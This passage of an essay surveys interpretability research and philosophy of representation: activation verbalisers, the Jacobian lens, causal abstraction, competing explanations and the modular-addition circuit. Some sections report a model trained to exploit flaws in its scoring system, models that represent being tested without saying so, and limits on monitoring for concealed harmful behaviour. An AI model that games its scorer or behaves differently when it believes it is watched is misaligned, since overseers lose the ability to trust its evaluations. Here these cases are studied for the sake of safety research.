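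Fluency doesn't guarantee that a description is accurate either. Before the main training, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both parts on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of texts. They had asked Claude to focus on what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each text, so the verbaliser began by imitating plausible guesses. In some early runs without this step, the descriptions became garbled even as the reconstruction score rose.

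The two parts could also develop a private code, in which ordinary words carry unusual meanings. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mainly on the ordinary meaning of the text. The descriptions could still contain false details, since paraphrasing and translation would preserve those too.

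Editing a description gives better evidence. While Claude Opus 4.6 was composing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the verbaliser's description mentioned "rabbit" as a likely rhyme. The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse and rebuilt activations from both versions. When they added the difference to the model's activation, the couplet ended with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. However, the edit might just have made those words more likely. In a second experiment, the model had to give an odd number, but its instructions contained code that rewarded even ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions made the model give odd numbers more often than a random change to the activation did. This is stronger evidence that the description captured something the model used, because the edit didn't mention the new answer, though the original behaviour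 depended on small details of the prompt.

The method may be most useful for finding things that a model represents but doesn't write. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted a transcript as showing awareness of a test if any of 50 sampled descriptions indicated it. More than 5 per cent of transcripts met this standard on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected a test. In ordinary coding sessions the figure was 4 per cent (two out of 50), and both of those sessions were about designing evaluations. Making the tests more realistic never raised the figure and often lowered it. The measure therefore seems to track something relevant, but the model might represent only that the text resembles a benchmark, without believing that a test is under way.

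The verbaliser can also add information that isn't in the activation. In one audit, researchers investigated a model trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers. The verbaliser's descriptions sometimes named the fictitious study from which the model had learned about these flaws, which helped the researchers find the cause of the model's behaviour. But the verbaliser had started as a copy of that model, so it had learned about the study too. It may have recognised the behaviour and added the study from its own training, in which case the description was useful but didn't report what the activation represented.

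### Representations that a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, read activations out in words without training a translator. Their Jacobian lens estimates how a small change to an activation would affect the model's present and later outputs, averaged over 1,000 prompts. For each token in the vocabulary, this gives a direction that tends to make the model produce that token. The averaging is meant to capture what the model is ready to output in general, rather than a direction's effect in one particular prompt.

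The J-space is the set of activations that can be built from a small number of these directions. Any activation can be split into a part close to the J-space and a remainder outside it. The J-space part never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance in the activations, but it had a large effect on what the model could report.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to think of a sport and then name it, it chose soccer. Swapping the components of its activations along the "Soccer" and "Rugby" directions made it answer "Rugby". We would partly expect this, because the lens selects directions for their effect on words. The results on reasoning are more informative. When the model was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it represented "spider" without writing the word, and swapping "spider" for "ant" changed its answer from eight to six. On 50 questions of this kind, such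 swaps produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time.

To test whether the J-space matters more than other parts of an activation, Gurnee and colleagues used other methods to find concept vectors and split each into a J-space part and a remainder. They then repeated the swaps with each part. The table gives the share of swaps that succeeded. A naming swap counted as a success if the new item was among the model's five most likely answers, and a reasoning swap if the new answer was the most likely one.

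| Task | J-space part | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Naming an item the model chose | 59% | 5% |
| Answering a question with an unspoken step | 61% | 28% |

When they also stopped the remainder from affecting the J-space, the remainder's success rate on reasoning fell to 6 per cent. In the naming task, the J-space part typically accounted for only 6 or 7 per cent of a concept vector's variance. A natural language autoencoder's description could therefore score 0.8 for reconstruction and still miss the small part of an activation that determines what the model says.

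Gurnee and colleagues also injected concepts while the model read a question about injected thoughts. They wrote the start of its answer, which claimed that it had detected one. Without an injection, the model's most likely guess was "elephant". With one, it named the injected concept in most trials. The model didn't say the word earlier in its answer, and the injection had stopped before the answer began, so ongoing injection can't explain the result. But the researchers had supplied the claim of detection, so the experiment tests only whether the model can name the injected concept. The result would be better evidence of introspection if the same injection had less effect when the model was asked to name any word.

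### What being reportable adds to being represented

A model can represent something and use it without being able to report it. Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 text with a fixed line width and asked it either to continue the text or to give the length of a line. When continuing the text, the model broke lines in about the right places, but numbers appeared in the lens only when it had to give the length. Swapping the forties for the sixties changed one answer from 46 to 65 but did not change where the model broke lines. The model evidently tracked line length in both cases but put it into a reportable form only when asked for it.

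Being able to report a content seems to let a model use it for more purposes. After reading a Spanish passage, the model could name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, or continue the passage. Replacing the model's representation of "Spanish" with that of "French" while it read the question changed the language it named and the author it gave, from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in Spanish. This experiment is less decisive than the one on line length because the replacement left the activations for the passage unchanged, and the model could have used those to continue it.

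Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the global workspace that some neuroscientists posit in the brain, which makes a small selection of information available to many processes at once. Their claim is about what the representations do, and they take no position on whether models have experiences.

A word from the lens still doesn't establish what a state represents. The lens labels a direction with the word that the direction tends to produce, which may differ from what activates the direction. If a language model had a state that responded to snow and made the model output "wolf", the lens would label the state "wolf". Millikan might accept that label, but Neander would not. A list such as "spider", "legs" and "eight" also can't show how the model combines the concepts, or whether it believes or only imagines the result.

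The lens also misses things. It can name only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. The model could break lines without using the J-space, so it might also carry out a well-practised harmful behaviour without using it. Monitoring the J-space and finding no suspicious words therefore doesn't show that the model represents nothing suspicious.

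## What an interpretation explains

Suppose a small network can add three numbers, so that it outputs 6 for the input 1, 2, 3. An interpreter finds a state in its middle layer that represents the number 3, and shows by intervention that later layers use it. She still doesn't know how the network adds, because the 3 might be the subtotal of 1 and 2 or a copy of the third number. To explain the answer, she has to show how the network's earlier states produce later ones and, finally, the total.

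### Mechanisms

Many philosophers once held that scientists explain an event by deriving it from a law. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, contrast this with mechanistic explanation, using the example of a metal rod that lengthens when heated. The law that metals expand with heat lets us derive that the rod will lengthen, but it doesn't show how this happens. The mechanistic explanation is that heat makes the rod's atoms vibrate more vigorously, which increases the average distance between them.

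Biologists have few strict laws, which is one reason philosophers of biology became interested in mechanisms. In 2000 Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver defined a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce a change from a starting condition to a finishing one. William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen similarly wrote in 2005 that a mechanism performs a function because of its parts, what the parts do and how they are organised. To explain how the heart pumps blood, for example, a physiologist identifies its chambers and valves and shows how their timing keeps the blood moving in one direction. A list of parts wouldn't be enough, because the same chambers and valves might pump nothing if they were arranged differently.

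Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook applied this view to neural networks in 2024. They object that research on explainable AI usually explains one aspect of a system at a time, such as which pixels affected a classification. This leaves out how the trained system works as a whole, which people need to know to judge whether it is safe. They therefore want AI researchers to combine several strategies of discovery, as life scientists do, until they know the system's functional organisation.

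Researchers can trace much of how Othello-GPT, a small model, computes the board from the list of moves and the legal moves from the board, but no one has described the shortcut that it may use late in the game. Machamer, Darden and Craver call an account with such gaps a mechanism sketch.

### Whether a network contains an explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations of neural networks that have four properties:

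1. Model-level: they concern the network itself, and not a larger system with tools and prompts.
2. Ontic: the things they mention are real, and not just useful fictions.
3. Causal-mechanistic: they follow the causes from input to output without gaps.
4. Falsifiable: a test could show that they are wrong.

This definition excludes explanations that rely on a model's written chain of thought. It also excludes the thought logs that Chalmers proposes, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi think a record of attitudes doesn't trace causes step by step. They don't regard the excluded work as less valuable. They also accept that explanations of a model may reveal little about an agent that depends heavily on tools or other agents.

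They also claim, more boldly, that a network which generalises well already contains an explanation of its own behaviour. This "ur-explanation" consists of the network's computations over its learned representations, and the interpreter's job is to extract it. An interpreter's account is faithful to the extent that the states it gives for each layer match the network's activations there. This standard is stricter than predicting the output. For example, if a network summing several numbers adds the first two first, an account on which it starts with the last two predicts every total correctly but is still unfaithful.

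Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt Hilary Putnam's argument that scientific theories predict so much so accurately that it would be a miracle if they weren't at least roughly true. They argue that because networks make accurate predictions about new data, their representations probably correspond to real structure in the world. They also argue that if an interpreter's account accurately predicts the activations at every layer, it would be a similar coincidence if her account didn't roughly match the ur-explanation. They conclude that there is a unique ur-explanation to find.

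The argument gives some reason to expect structure inside a successful network, but success doesn't show that only one account of the structure is correct. Physicists can describe the same motions with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which start from different quantities and make identical predictions. Having a mechanism also may not amount to containing an explanation, since a heart pumps blood without containing an account of how it does so. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that every network has a trivial explanation, a complete record of its arithmetic for a given input, which is rarely illuminating. They also accept that some models memorise answers or rely on a collection of faulty rules of thumb. So every output has causes inside the network, but whether anyone can describe those causes briefly and intelligibly depends on the network.

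### Causal abstraction on a sum

Researchers can use causal abstraction to test a proposed description. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) argue that causal abstraction also defines what it is for a physical system to implement a computation.

Suppose the interpreter's hypothesis is that the network computes a subtotal, S = a + b, and then adds c. She tests it as follows:

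1. She runs the algorithm on a base input, (1, 2, 3). S is 3 and the output is 6.
2. She runs it on a source input, (4, 5, 6). S is 9.
3. She runs it on the base input again but replaces S with 9. Since c is still 3, the algorithm outputs 12.
4. She makes the same swap in the network. She copies the state that supposedly holds S from the source run into the base run, and lets the later layers finish.

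The network passes if it outputs 12. The swap is called an interchange intervention, a form of patching in which the algorithm is used to predict the exact result.

One success is weak evidence. In this example, the network would also output 12 if the state held b + c or a + c. Each number in the source is three more than its counterpart in the base, so replacing any two of them raises the total by six. A source of (10, 20, 30) separates the hypotheses:

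| What the state holds | Output after a swap from (4, 5, 6) | Output after a swap from (10, 20, 30) |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 33 |
| b + c | 12 | 51 |
| a + c | 12 | 42 |
| a alone | 9 | 15 |

Researchers therefore make many swaps and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. If the outputs match after 180 of 200 swaps, the accuracy is 0.9. On a yes-or-no task, guessing would give about 0.5.

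For an exact match, the agreement has to hold for every intervention *i* in a chosen set:

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the low-level system, such as a network, and H is the high-level algorithm. The function τ translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The equation means that the interpreter gets the same result whether she intervenes on the network and translates the outcome, or translates the intervention and runs the algorithm with it.

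A variable in the algorithm need not correspond to a single neuron. Geiger and colleagues use a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees, in which the subject judges whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. A pair of circles matches a pair of squares, because the objects within each pair are the same. Two pairs that each contain different objects also match. One algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. In a small network they designed by hand, two units handle the first pair, x₁ and x₂. One computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) and the other max(0, x₂ − x₁). Both are zero if the objects are the same, and exactly one is positive if they differ. The variable "the first pair is the same" therefore corresponds to whether the two units have equal values.

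Trained networks are rarely this tidy. When researchers trained a network on the task, they couldn't find sets of neurons that matched the algorithm's variables. They did find a match after rotating the layer's activation space so that each variable had its own coordinates. They found the rotation with distributed alignment search, which adjusts it until as many swaps as possible succeed. A rotation is a simple example of an alignment map, a reversible rule for translating activations into new coordinates. The result of the test therefore depends on which maps researchers allow.

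### Whether everything implements every program

Philosophers had already found that claims about computation become empty if the map can be chosen freely enough. Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a simple kind of program that moves from one state to another. Suppose the program alternates between two states, A and B. A rock is never in exactly the same physical condition twice, so its conditions at four successive moments, r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄, are all different. If we define A as "r₁ or r₃" and B as "r₂ or r₄", the rock goes through A, B, A, B and so runs the program. John Searle claimed in 1992 that, by such a standard, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar. If they are right, we learn nothing about a brain or network from the claim that it implements an algorithm.

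Chalmers replied in 1996 that a program also specifies what would happen in other circumstances. The map for the rock covers only four moments and doesn't settle what the rock would have done if it had started in state B. He also required that a program's state have several parts, each matched to a separate part of the physical system, with matching causal relations among them. A rock has no part that someone could change from "S = 3" to "S = 9" to make it output 12. Causal abstraction makes Chalmers's requirement precise, since every swap tests a claim about what would have happened.

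The requirement isn't strict enough if the map can be any reversible function. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, any algorithm for a task then counts as an abstraction of a network that solves the task, even when researchers test the algorithm with interchange interventions. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that every layer gives different inputs different activations, and that every layer has some activation that would produce each possible output. It also assumes that the network has room for the algorithm's variables.

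In the adding network, for example, each input has its own activation, so a complicated enough map can recognise the activation for (1, 2, 3) and assign it S = 3 and c = 3. If the interpreter then changes S to 9, the map can translate the new values back into an activation that makes the later layers output 12. The swap succeeds even if the network never computes a + b, because the map does the addition.

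### What flexible maps did in practice

Sutter and colleagues then checked whether this problem could arise in practice. They trained a three-layer network to more than 99 per cent accuracy on the task with two pairs, and tested it with three kinds of map. The simplest left the neurons as they were, the next allowed rotations, and the most flexible was itself a neural network that can run in reverse.

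With rotations, the accuracy of the algorithm that compares both pairs fell substantially in the third layer. A researcher might conclude that the network no longer keeps the two comparisons separate there. With the flexible map, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, and over 80 per cent even on a network with random weights. But an algorithm whose only intermediate step is to copy the first object did not fit with any of the three maps, and its accuracy stayed at around 50 per cent. Sutter and colleagues suggest that their flexible map was too small for this algorithm, because the layers did seem to carry the information.

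They also studied Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million weights. The models had to complete sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, where the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm's intermediate variable records whether the two names appear in the same order the second time, and the algorithm uses this to choose the name. With a flexible map, the algorithm reached 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights. The largest model began to learn the task only at around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect results at every stage of training. Rotations approached this accuracy only at the end, and their results followed the model's own performance more closely.

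The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it doesn't cover the results on random models. A random model can't choose the right name, so when swaps in it succeed, the map must be supplying that ability. Anyone who reports a high accuracy for a trained model should also report the accuracy of the same kind of map on an untrained one.

One remedy is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. This avoids the theorem, but it assumes that the network encodes the algorithm's variables linearly, which is part of what researchers want to find out. Another is to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. Researchers never agreed on how to do this for probes, and Sutter and colleagues don't think there is a principled way to do it here either. The most promising remedy is to test a map on inputs that weren't in its training data. When Sutter and colleagues tested a map on new names,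 its accuracy was low. A map that had found something the model itself uses to track names should have kept working.

### Implementing an algorithm and explaining behaviour

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They grant that, in a minimal sense, every network that meets the theorem's conditions implements every algorithm for its task, because the map would let someone control the network in the way the algorithm describes. But they deny that every such claim explains much.

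Geiger and colleagues give the example of another circuit for comparing two pairs. It computes the final answer in a single step and separately records whether the items in the first pair match. Together, these two values determine whether the items in the second pair match, so a map can assign a value to that variable too. But no part of the circuit compares the second pair on its own. To make the circuit behave as if the items in the first pair differed, an engineer would have to rewrite the rule that produces the answer. Many people would deny that this circuit solves the task by comparing the items in each pair and then comparing the results. Geiger and colleagues think this intuition is about good explanation.

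Such a map doesn't reliably predict what will happen in new cases. If a child solves the task with shapes and faces by comparing each pair, she should still succeed when arrows replace the faces, as long as she can tell up from down. If she fails, that explanation was wrong or too general. A study by Huang and colleagues (2025) similarly found that variables located with linear maps helped predict how a language model would do on variants of a task, such as a question about prices that switches to an unfamiliar currency.

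This answers the triviality problem well, but it makes explanation a matter of degree. An algorithm may predict a model's behaviour well on one range of inputs and badly on another, and then there may be no simple answer to whether the model "really" uses it. An interpreter should therefore fit the map on some kinds of input, test it on others, and report how much the test inputs differed from those used for fitting.

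### Many explanations of one small network

Even without flexible maps, several explanations can fit the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks so small that they could list huge numbers of candidate explanations and test each one. Their main example is a network that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. An algorithm can compute it as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". These always give the same answer but take different steps.

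Some researchers first look for a circuit, a part of the network that gives the right answers by itself, and then interpret its neurons. In a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. Each circuit had on average about 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates, or 45,543 in total. Other researchers start with an algorithm and use interchange interventions to look for neurons that match its variables. Méloux and colleagues tried this with two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

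The numbers grew quickly with the size of the network:

| Method | Median number of explanations, 2 neurons per hidden layer | Median number, 5 neurons per hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit first | 38 | 910,000 |
| Algorithm first | 8 | 3,700 |

Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one match for an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though the reduction levelled off after four gates. The problem also appeared in a larger network that learned to tell handwritten zeros from ones, where the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

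These counts probably exaggerate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, even when the neurons are partly redundant copies. A circuit that can compute XOR by itself may not be what the whole network relies on. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so few swaps can tell the candidates apart. But the matches for whole algorithms did pass interventions, and a larger network gave more of them. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may differ from their toy networks, but they reasonably ask anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale to show why.

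Pluralists about how to divide a network might not be surprised, but they usually have in mind explanations that serve different purposes. Méloux and colleagues kept the purpose and the standard of success fixed, so their results count directly against the claim that each network has a unique ur-explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could reply that an explanation has to match the activations at every layer, which would rule out many of the circuits, but they haven't shown that this requirement would leave only one.

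Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. In these experiments simplicity never singled out one candidate, and one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a different algorithm. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out, and testing it by several independent standards. They also consider giving up on uniqueness. An engineer who only needs to predict and control a network can use any explanation that works for that. An auditor who wants to know whether a model checks for permission before it acts needs more, because two algorithms that agree on every tested input may behave differently on an untested one.

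### What representation adds to the causes

If researchers knew every cause inside a network, it isn't obvious what they would gain by adding that some of its states represent things. Shea and Yetman answer that representation unifies behaviour that would otherwise need many explanations, as with the squirrel that reaches the feeder by different routes. The adding network outputs 12 for (1, 2, 9), (5, 4, 3) and many other inputs, with different activations each time. A neuron-by-neuron account would need a separate calculation for each input, while the claim that one state holds the subtotal covers them all. That claim also predicts how the network will fail. If something makes the subtotal one too high, the answer will be too.

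Frances Egan agrees that such descriptions are useful but thinks ordinary contents aren't part of the explanation itself. On her view, a computational theory explains a capacity by specifying the mathematical function a system computes, how the system computes it, and the facts about its environment that make this useful. The theorist then adds a gloss in everyday terms to connect the theory with the capacity she set out to explain. In Egan's standard example, from Marr's theory of vision, an early stage of the visual system computes a function of light intensities. In our world, sharp changes in its output usually coincide with the edges of objects, so we say it represents edges. In a world with very different light, the same device would compute the same function, but we would describe it differently.

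Her view fits the adding network well. If a café uses the network to add up bills, we might say S represents the cost of the first two items. If a courier uses it to add up distances, we would say S represents the length of the first two legs of the journey. The network is the same in both cases, and "a + b" explains its answers in both. Egan can also accept that nothing settles whether the classifier's unit represents snow or wolves, since theorists may choose whichever gloss suits their question.

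Language models are a harder case for Egan. Marr offered a precise mathematical function, but no one has a short mathematical description of what a model computes when it recognises French or refuses a harmful request. The only compact descriptions we have mention French and harm. Egan could reply that this reflects our ignorance rather than the nature of the model. But an interpreter who gave up all such descriptions today would lose the generalisations used to predict what the model will do.

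The two views also differ about mistakes. Suppose the network adds correctly except that it always treats 4 + 5 as 8. We would naturally say that it misrepresents the subtotal in that case. But the algorithm "add the numbers, except that 4 and 5 make 8" describes the network perfectly, and by that standard the network makes no mistake. Geiger and colleagues point out that we can speak of misrepresentation here only if we prefer the simpler but slightly less accurate algorithm.

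They suggest two reasons to prefer it. The first is that simple algorithms may predict new cases better, although Egan could say that this is a fact about what theorists find useful. The second is that the system itself might treat the wrong answer as an error and tend to correct it. This standard would not depend on the theorist, and it is closer to what Shea wants. Training provides such correction, but a network with frozen weights meets the standard only if another part of the system, such as a program that checks the answers, detects the error and acts on it.

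### Whether the search is feasible

Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham studied in 2024 how hard it is to find circuits. Checking every subset of neurons quickly becomes impractical, since a network with 30 neurons has about a billion subsets and one with 300 has more than there are atoms in the observable universe. They proved that for many questions about circuits in simple networks, no efficient method exists unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false. In many cases, the same holds even for finding an approximate answer. Méloux and colleagues take such results as a sign that mechanistic interpretability may have fundamental limits.

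These proofs concern methods that must work for every possible network. Training may produce networks that are much easier to analyse than the worst case, just as physiologists worked out the heart without a method for every conceivable organ. Adolfi and colleagues also showed that some more modest questions can be answered efficiently. The proofs matter most when someone needs a guarantee. A researcher who uses a fast approximate method to find a circuit usually can't be sure that it is the smallest one, or that the model has no other circuit for the same behaviour. A safety case that depends on having found every circuit for deception would need that assurance.

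Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott raised a different objection in 2025, that the search for mechanisms is misguided. They argue that large networks are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, whose behaviour doesn't reduce to a few simple mechanisms. A model can take up terabytes, so any account short enough for a person to grasp will probably leave out much of what matters. They add that years of work has produced little of practical use, and mention Google DeepMind's decision that March to give sparse autoencoders lower priority. They recommend working from the top down instead, studying patterns across a whole layer's activations and using them to monitor and steer models.

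The argument from size is a good reason to doubt that we can explain everything a model does. In the Gemma 3 family, for example, explaining one prediction takes many more active neurons in the larger models. The argument is weaker against explanations of particular behaviours, since researchers found out how Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks without having to understand the whole model.

Top-down methods and mechanistic explanations also overlap, because large-scale patterns can be causes. Meteorologists explain a storm by the fronts and air pressure that cause it, without tracking individual molecules. Causal abstraction likewise allows a variable to correspond to a pattern across a whole layer, as long as changing the pattern has the effects that the explanation predicts. A direction that Hendrycks and Hiscott would use to monitor honesty has to pass the same tests as any other direction,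 or it may track something that merely accompanies honesty.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that their programme depends on a conjecture they call explanatory optimism. In its weak form, it holds that people could understand most of the important behaviour of AI systems, given good explanations and enough time. It would be false if these systems relied heavily on what they call alien concepts, which no explanation could help people understand. They offer no argument for the conjecture and ask other researchers to state it precisely and try to prove or refute it.

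## Judging whether a model understands

Even if researchers could explain every step by which a model answers questions about medicine, someone could still ask whether the model understands medicine. We usually judge people's understanding by their behaviour. If a student can answer new questions about a disease and explain why a treatment works, her examiners conclude that she understands the disease. Two thought experiments from around 1980 persuaded many philosophers that such behaviour isn't enough to show that a machine understands.

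### Searle's room and Block's machine

In his Chinese Room thought experiment (1980), John Searle imagines sitting alone in a room with a rulebook in English while people pass him slips of Chinese writing, which he can't read. He matches the characters by shape, copies out the characters the rulebook prescribes in reply, and passes them back. The rulebook is so good that the people outside take him for a fluent reader. Searle is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He concludes that no computer could understand a language just by running the right program.

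Many critics reply that Searle is only one component of a system that might understand Chinese as a whole, just as a brain can although none of its neurons does. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Nobody could carry out so many steps from memory, so our intuition about this case is weak evidence. But the critics' reply shows only that Searle's failure to understand Chinese doesn't settle whether the system understands it.

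The other thought experiment is Ned Block's look-up machine, now often called Blockhead. In Block's 1981 version, the programmers fill its store of conversations with replies that his aunt Bertha might give. The machine would then talk as sensibly as Bertha, but the programmers would have done all the thinking. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

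If Block is right, interpretability research can supply evidence about understanding that a model's behaviour doesn't provide. On Searle's view, no discovery about a model's computations could show that it understands, because he could carry out the same computations in his room without gaining that understanding. Anyone who looks for understanding inside a model must therefore reject Searle's conclusion or use "understanding" in a functional sense, to mean whatever lets people connect what they know and apply it to new cases.

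### Whether language models look up their answers

A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 12. Yetman argues that language models can't be relying only on such tables, because they succeed on inputs that are very unlikely to have been in their training data. His examples are Othello-GPT's legal moves in games withheld from its training, and the colour study by Patel and Pavlick. In that study, the right colour name was among the model's three most likely answers 34 per cent of the time with the true colour codes and 36 per cent with rotated codes, but only 13 per cent with shuffled codes. These scores are low partly because near matches were marked wrong, such as "wine" when the expected answer was "dark red". The comparison still matters, because a table of memorised codes wouldn't contain the rotated ones.

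Some critics accept that models don't store exact answers but say the models perform "approximate retrieval", which means finding stored items that resemble the input. Yetman illustrates this with a program that translates English words into French by comparing pairs of letters. The program stores "cat" with "chat" and "kitten" with "chaton". Given the new word "kitty", it outputs "chaton" because three of the four letter pairs in "kitty" (ki, it, tt) also occur in "kitten". Yetman replies that such a program still uses representations, because it compares the input with stored representations of letter pairs.

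This reply refutes the claim that models have no representations, which is all Yetman intends, but it does little to show that models understand. The word "kitchen" also shares three letter pairs with "kitten" (ki, it, en) and none with "cat", so the program would translate it as "chaton" too. The program represents spelling, but it would need to represent something closer to meaning to translate well.

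The writer Ted Chiang made a related objection in 2023 when he compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web, a compressed copy that has lost the exact words. Yetman answers that compression and representation are compatible. A file that lists the first thousand square numbers can be compressed into the rule "multiply each number by itself", and a system that has found this rule has more than an approximate copy of the list. Whether a model has found rules like this is an empirical question.

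### The redescription fallacy

The fact that a language model only predicts the next token does not by itself show that it can't understand anything. The common argument that it does is an example of what Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner call the redescription fallacy, which is inferring that a system lacks a capacity because its workings can be described in simpler, less impressive terms. By the same reasoning, brains couldn't think, because they are only cells that exchange electrical and chemical signals. The argument about language models needs the further premise that nothing that merely predicts tokens could understand.

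Futrell and Mahowald criticise a similar argument in linguistics, which they call the String Statistics Strawman. Early statistical models of word sequences couldn't capture grammar, and language models also learn statistically from strings of words, so critics infer that they can't capture grammar either. One of their examples shows why the inference fails. To turn "The bird that can sing is asleep" into a question, an English speaker moves "is", the main verb. A learner who relied on word order might move the first suitable verb and get "Can the bird that sing is asleep?" In 2018, recurrent networks trained on such examples learned a rule based on word order. In 2025, models trained on the same examples with a different objective learned the rule based on grammatical structure.

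So we can't tell what a model learned just from a description of what it learned from. Futrell and Mahowald go further and say that the best models in 2026 are so fluent that it is hard to deny they have some understanding of language. Block would not accept fluency as proof, and avoiding the redescription fallacy doesn't supply the missing evidence, which has to come from what happens inside the models.

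### Three kinds of understanding

Several philosophers hold that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) uses this idea to distinguish three kinds of understanding, each with its own evidence inside the model.

1. Conceptual understanding connects the different ways in which one thing can appear. The evidence is a feature that responds to all of them, responds most strongly to that thing alone, and affects what the model does.
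2. State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts, such as that Marie Curie was a physicist. The evidence is a mechanism that leads from one feature to another or, for changing facts, an internal record that the model updates.
3. Principled understanding connects many facts through a rule. The evidence is a circuit that computes the right answer for a whole class of inputs, including ones that were not in the training data.

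Their main example of the first kind is the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Another is a feature for eyes, which responds to the word in several languages, to the colon in the typed face ":)" and to lines of computer code that draw eyes. Evidence for the second kind comes partly from MLP layers, which can add facts to what a model has recognised. In an idealised example, when the bridge feature is active, an MLP layer adds the directions for "in San Francisco" and "opened in 1937" to the residual stream. They cite Othello-GPT's record of the board as an example involving changing facts.

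A mechanism can be general without amounting to principled understanding. Many language models contain induction heads, attention components that complete repeated sequences. If "Michael Jordan" occurs early in a text and "Michael" occurs again, the induction heads make "Jordan" more likely as the next word. They work equally well on random tokens, so they don't depend on memorised names. But Beckmann and Queloz don't count this as principled understanding, because the mechanism copies a pattern without connecting any facts.

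### How a network learned to add on a circle

Their best case of principled understanding is a 2023 study in which Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition, which wraps round as hours do on a clock. The numbers ran from 0 to 112, and 113 was subtracted from any total above 112, so 55 + 71 gave 13 instead of 126. The researchers gave the network some of the 12,769 possible sums with their answers and kept the rest for testing.

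The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on the test sums, which suggests that it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the test sums rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking". When they analysed the trained network, they found that it did the sums by adding angles.

The network represents each number *a* as an angle of 360*ka*/113 degrees, where *k* is a whole number that sets how fast the angle turns as *a* increases. It stores the cosine and sine of the angle, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. If A and B are the angles for the two numbers, it can calculate the coordinates for their sum with two formulas from school trigonometry:

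cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

Angles repeat after a full turn, so the wrapping happens automatically. The network then gives every possible answer *c* a score:

score = cos(360*k*(a + b − c)/113)

The score is 1 when *c* is the right answer. A single circle isn't precise enough to pick out that answer, because nearby answers score almost as highly when *k* is small, and distant answers can do so when *k* is large. The table shows this for 55 + 71, with two illustrative values of *k*.

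| Possible answer | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (right) | 1 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 14 | 0.998 | 0.849 | 1.85 |
| 47 | −0.314 | 0.998 | 0.68 |

Adding the scores separates the right answer from both rivals. The trained network combined five values of *k*.

Nanda and colleagues also traced how this method replaced the memorised answers. At different points in training, they disabled either the parts of the network that added angles or everything else, and measured what the remaining parts could do. The network first memorised answers, then formed the circuit for adding angles while the memorised answers were still in place. Test accuracy jumped to nearly perfect only in a third phase, when the memorised answers faded. The network had therefore learned the method gradually, even though its test accuracy rose suddenly.

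The memorised answers faded because of weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Memorising thousands of separate sums takes larger weights than computing them all with a single circuit, so once the circuit worked, removing the memorised answers reduced the penalty. The models grokked only when the researchers used such a penalty.

### The same answers from a different algorithm

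Later in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that some networks do modular addition in another way, which they called the Pizza algorithm. These networks also place numbers on circles, but they average the two points instead of adding their angles. On a clock face, the midpoint of the straight line between 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 7. Doubling 7 gives 14, which is 2 o'clock, the right answer for 9 + 5. The midpoint between 11 and 3 lies in the direction of 1, and doubling 1 also gives 2. The network therefore has to treat opposite directions, such as 1 and 7, as equivalent.

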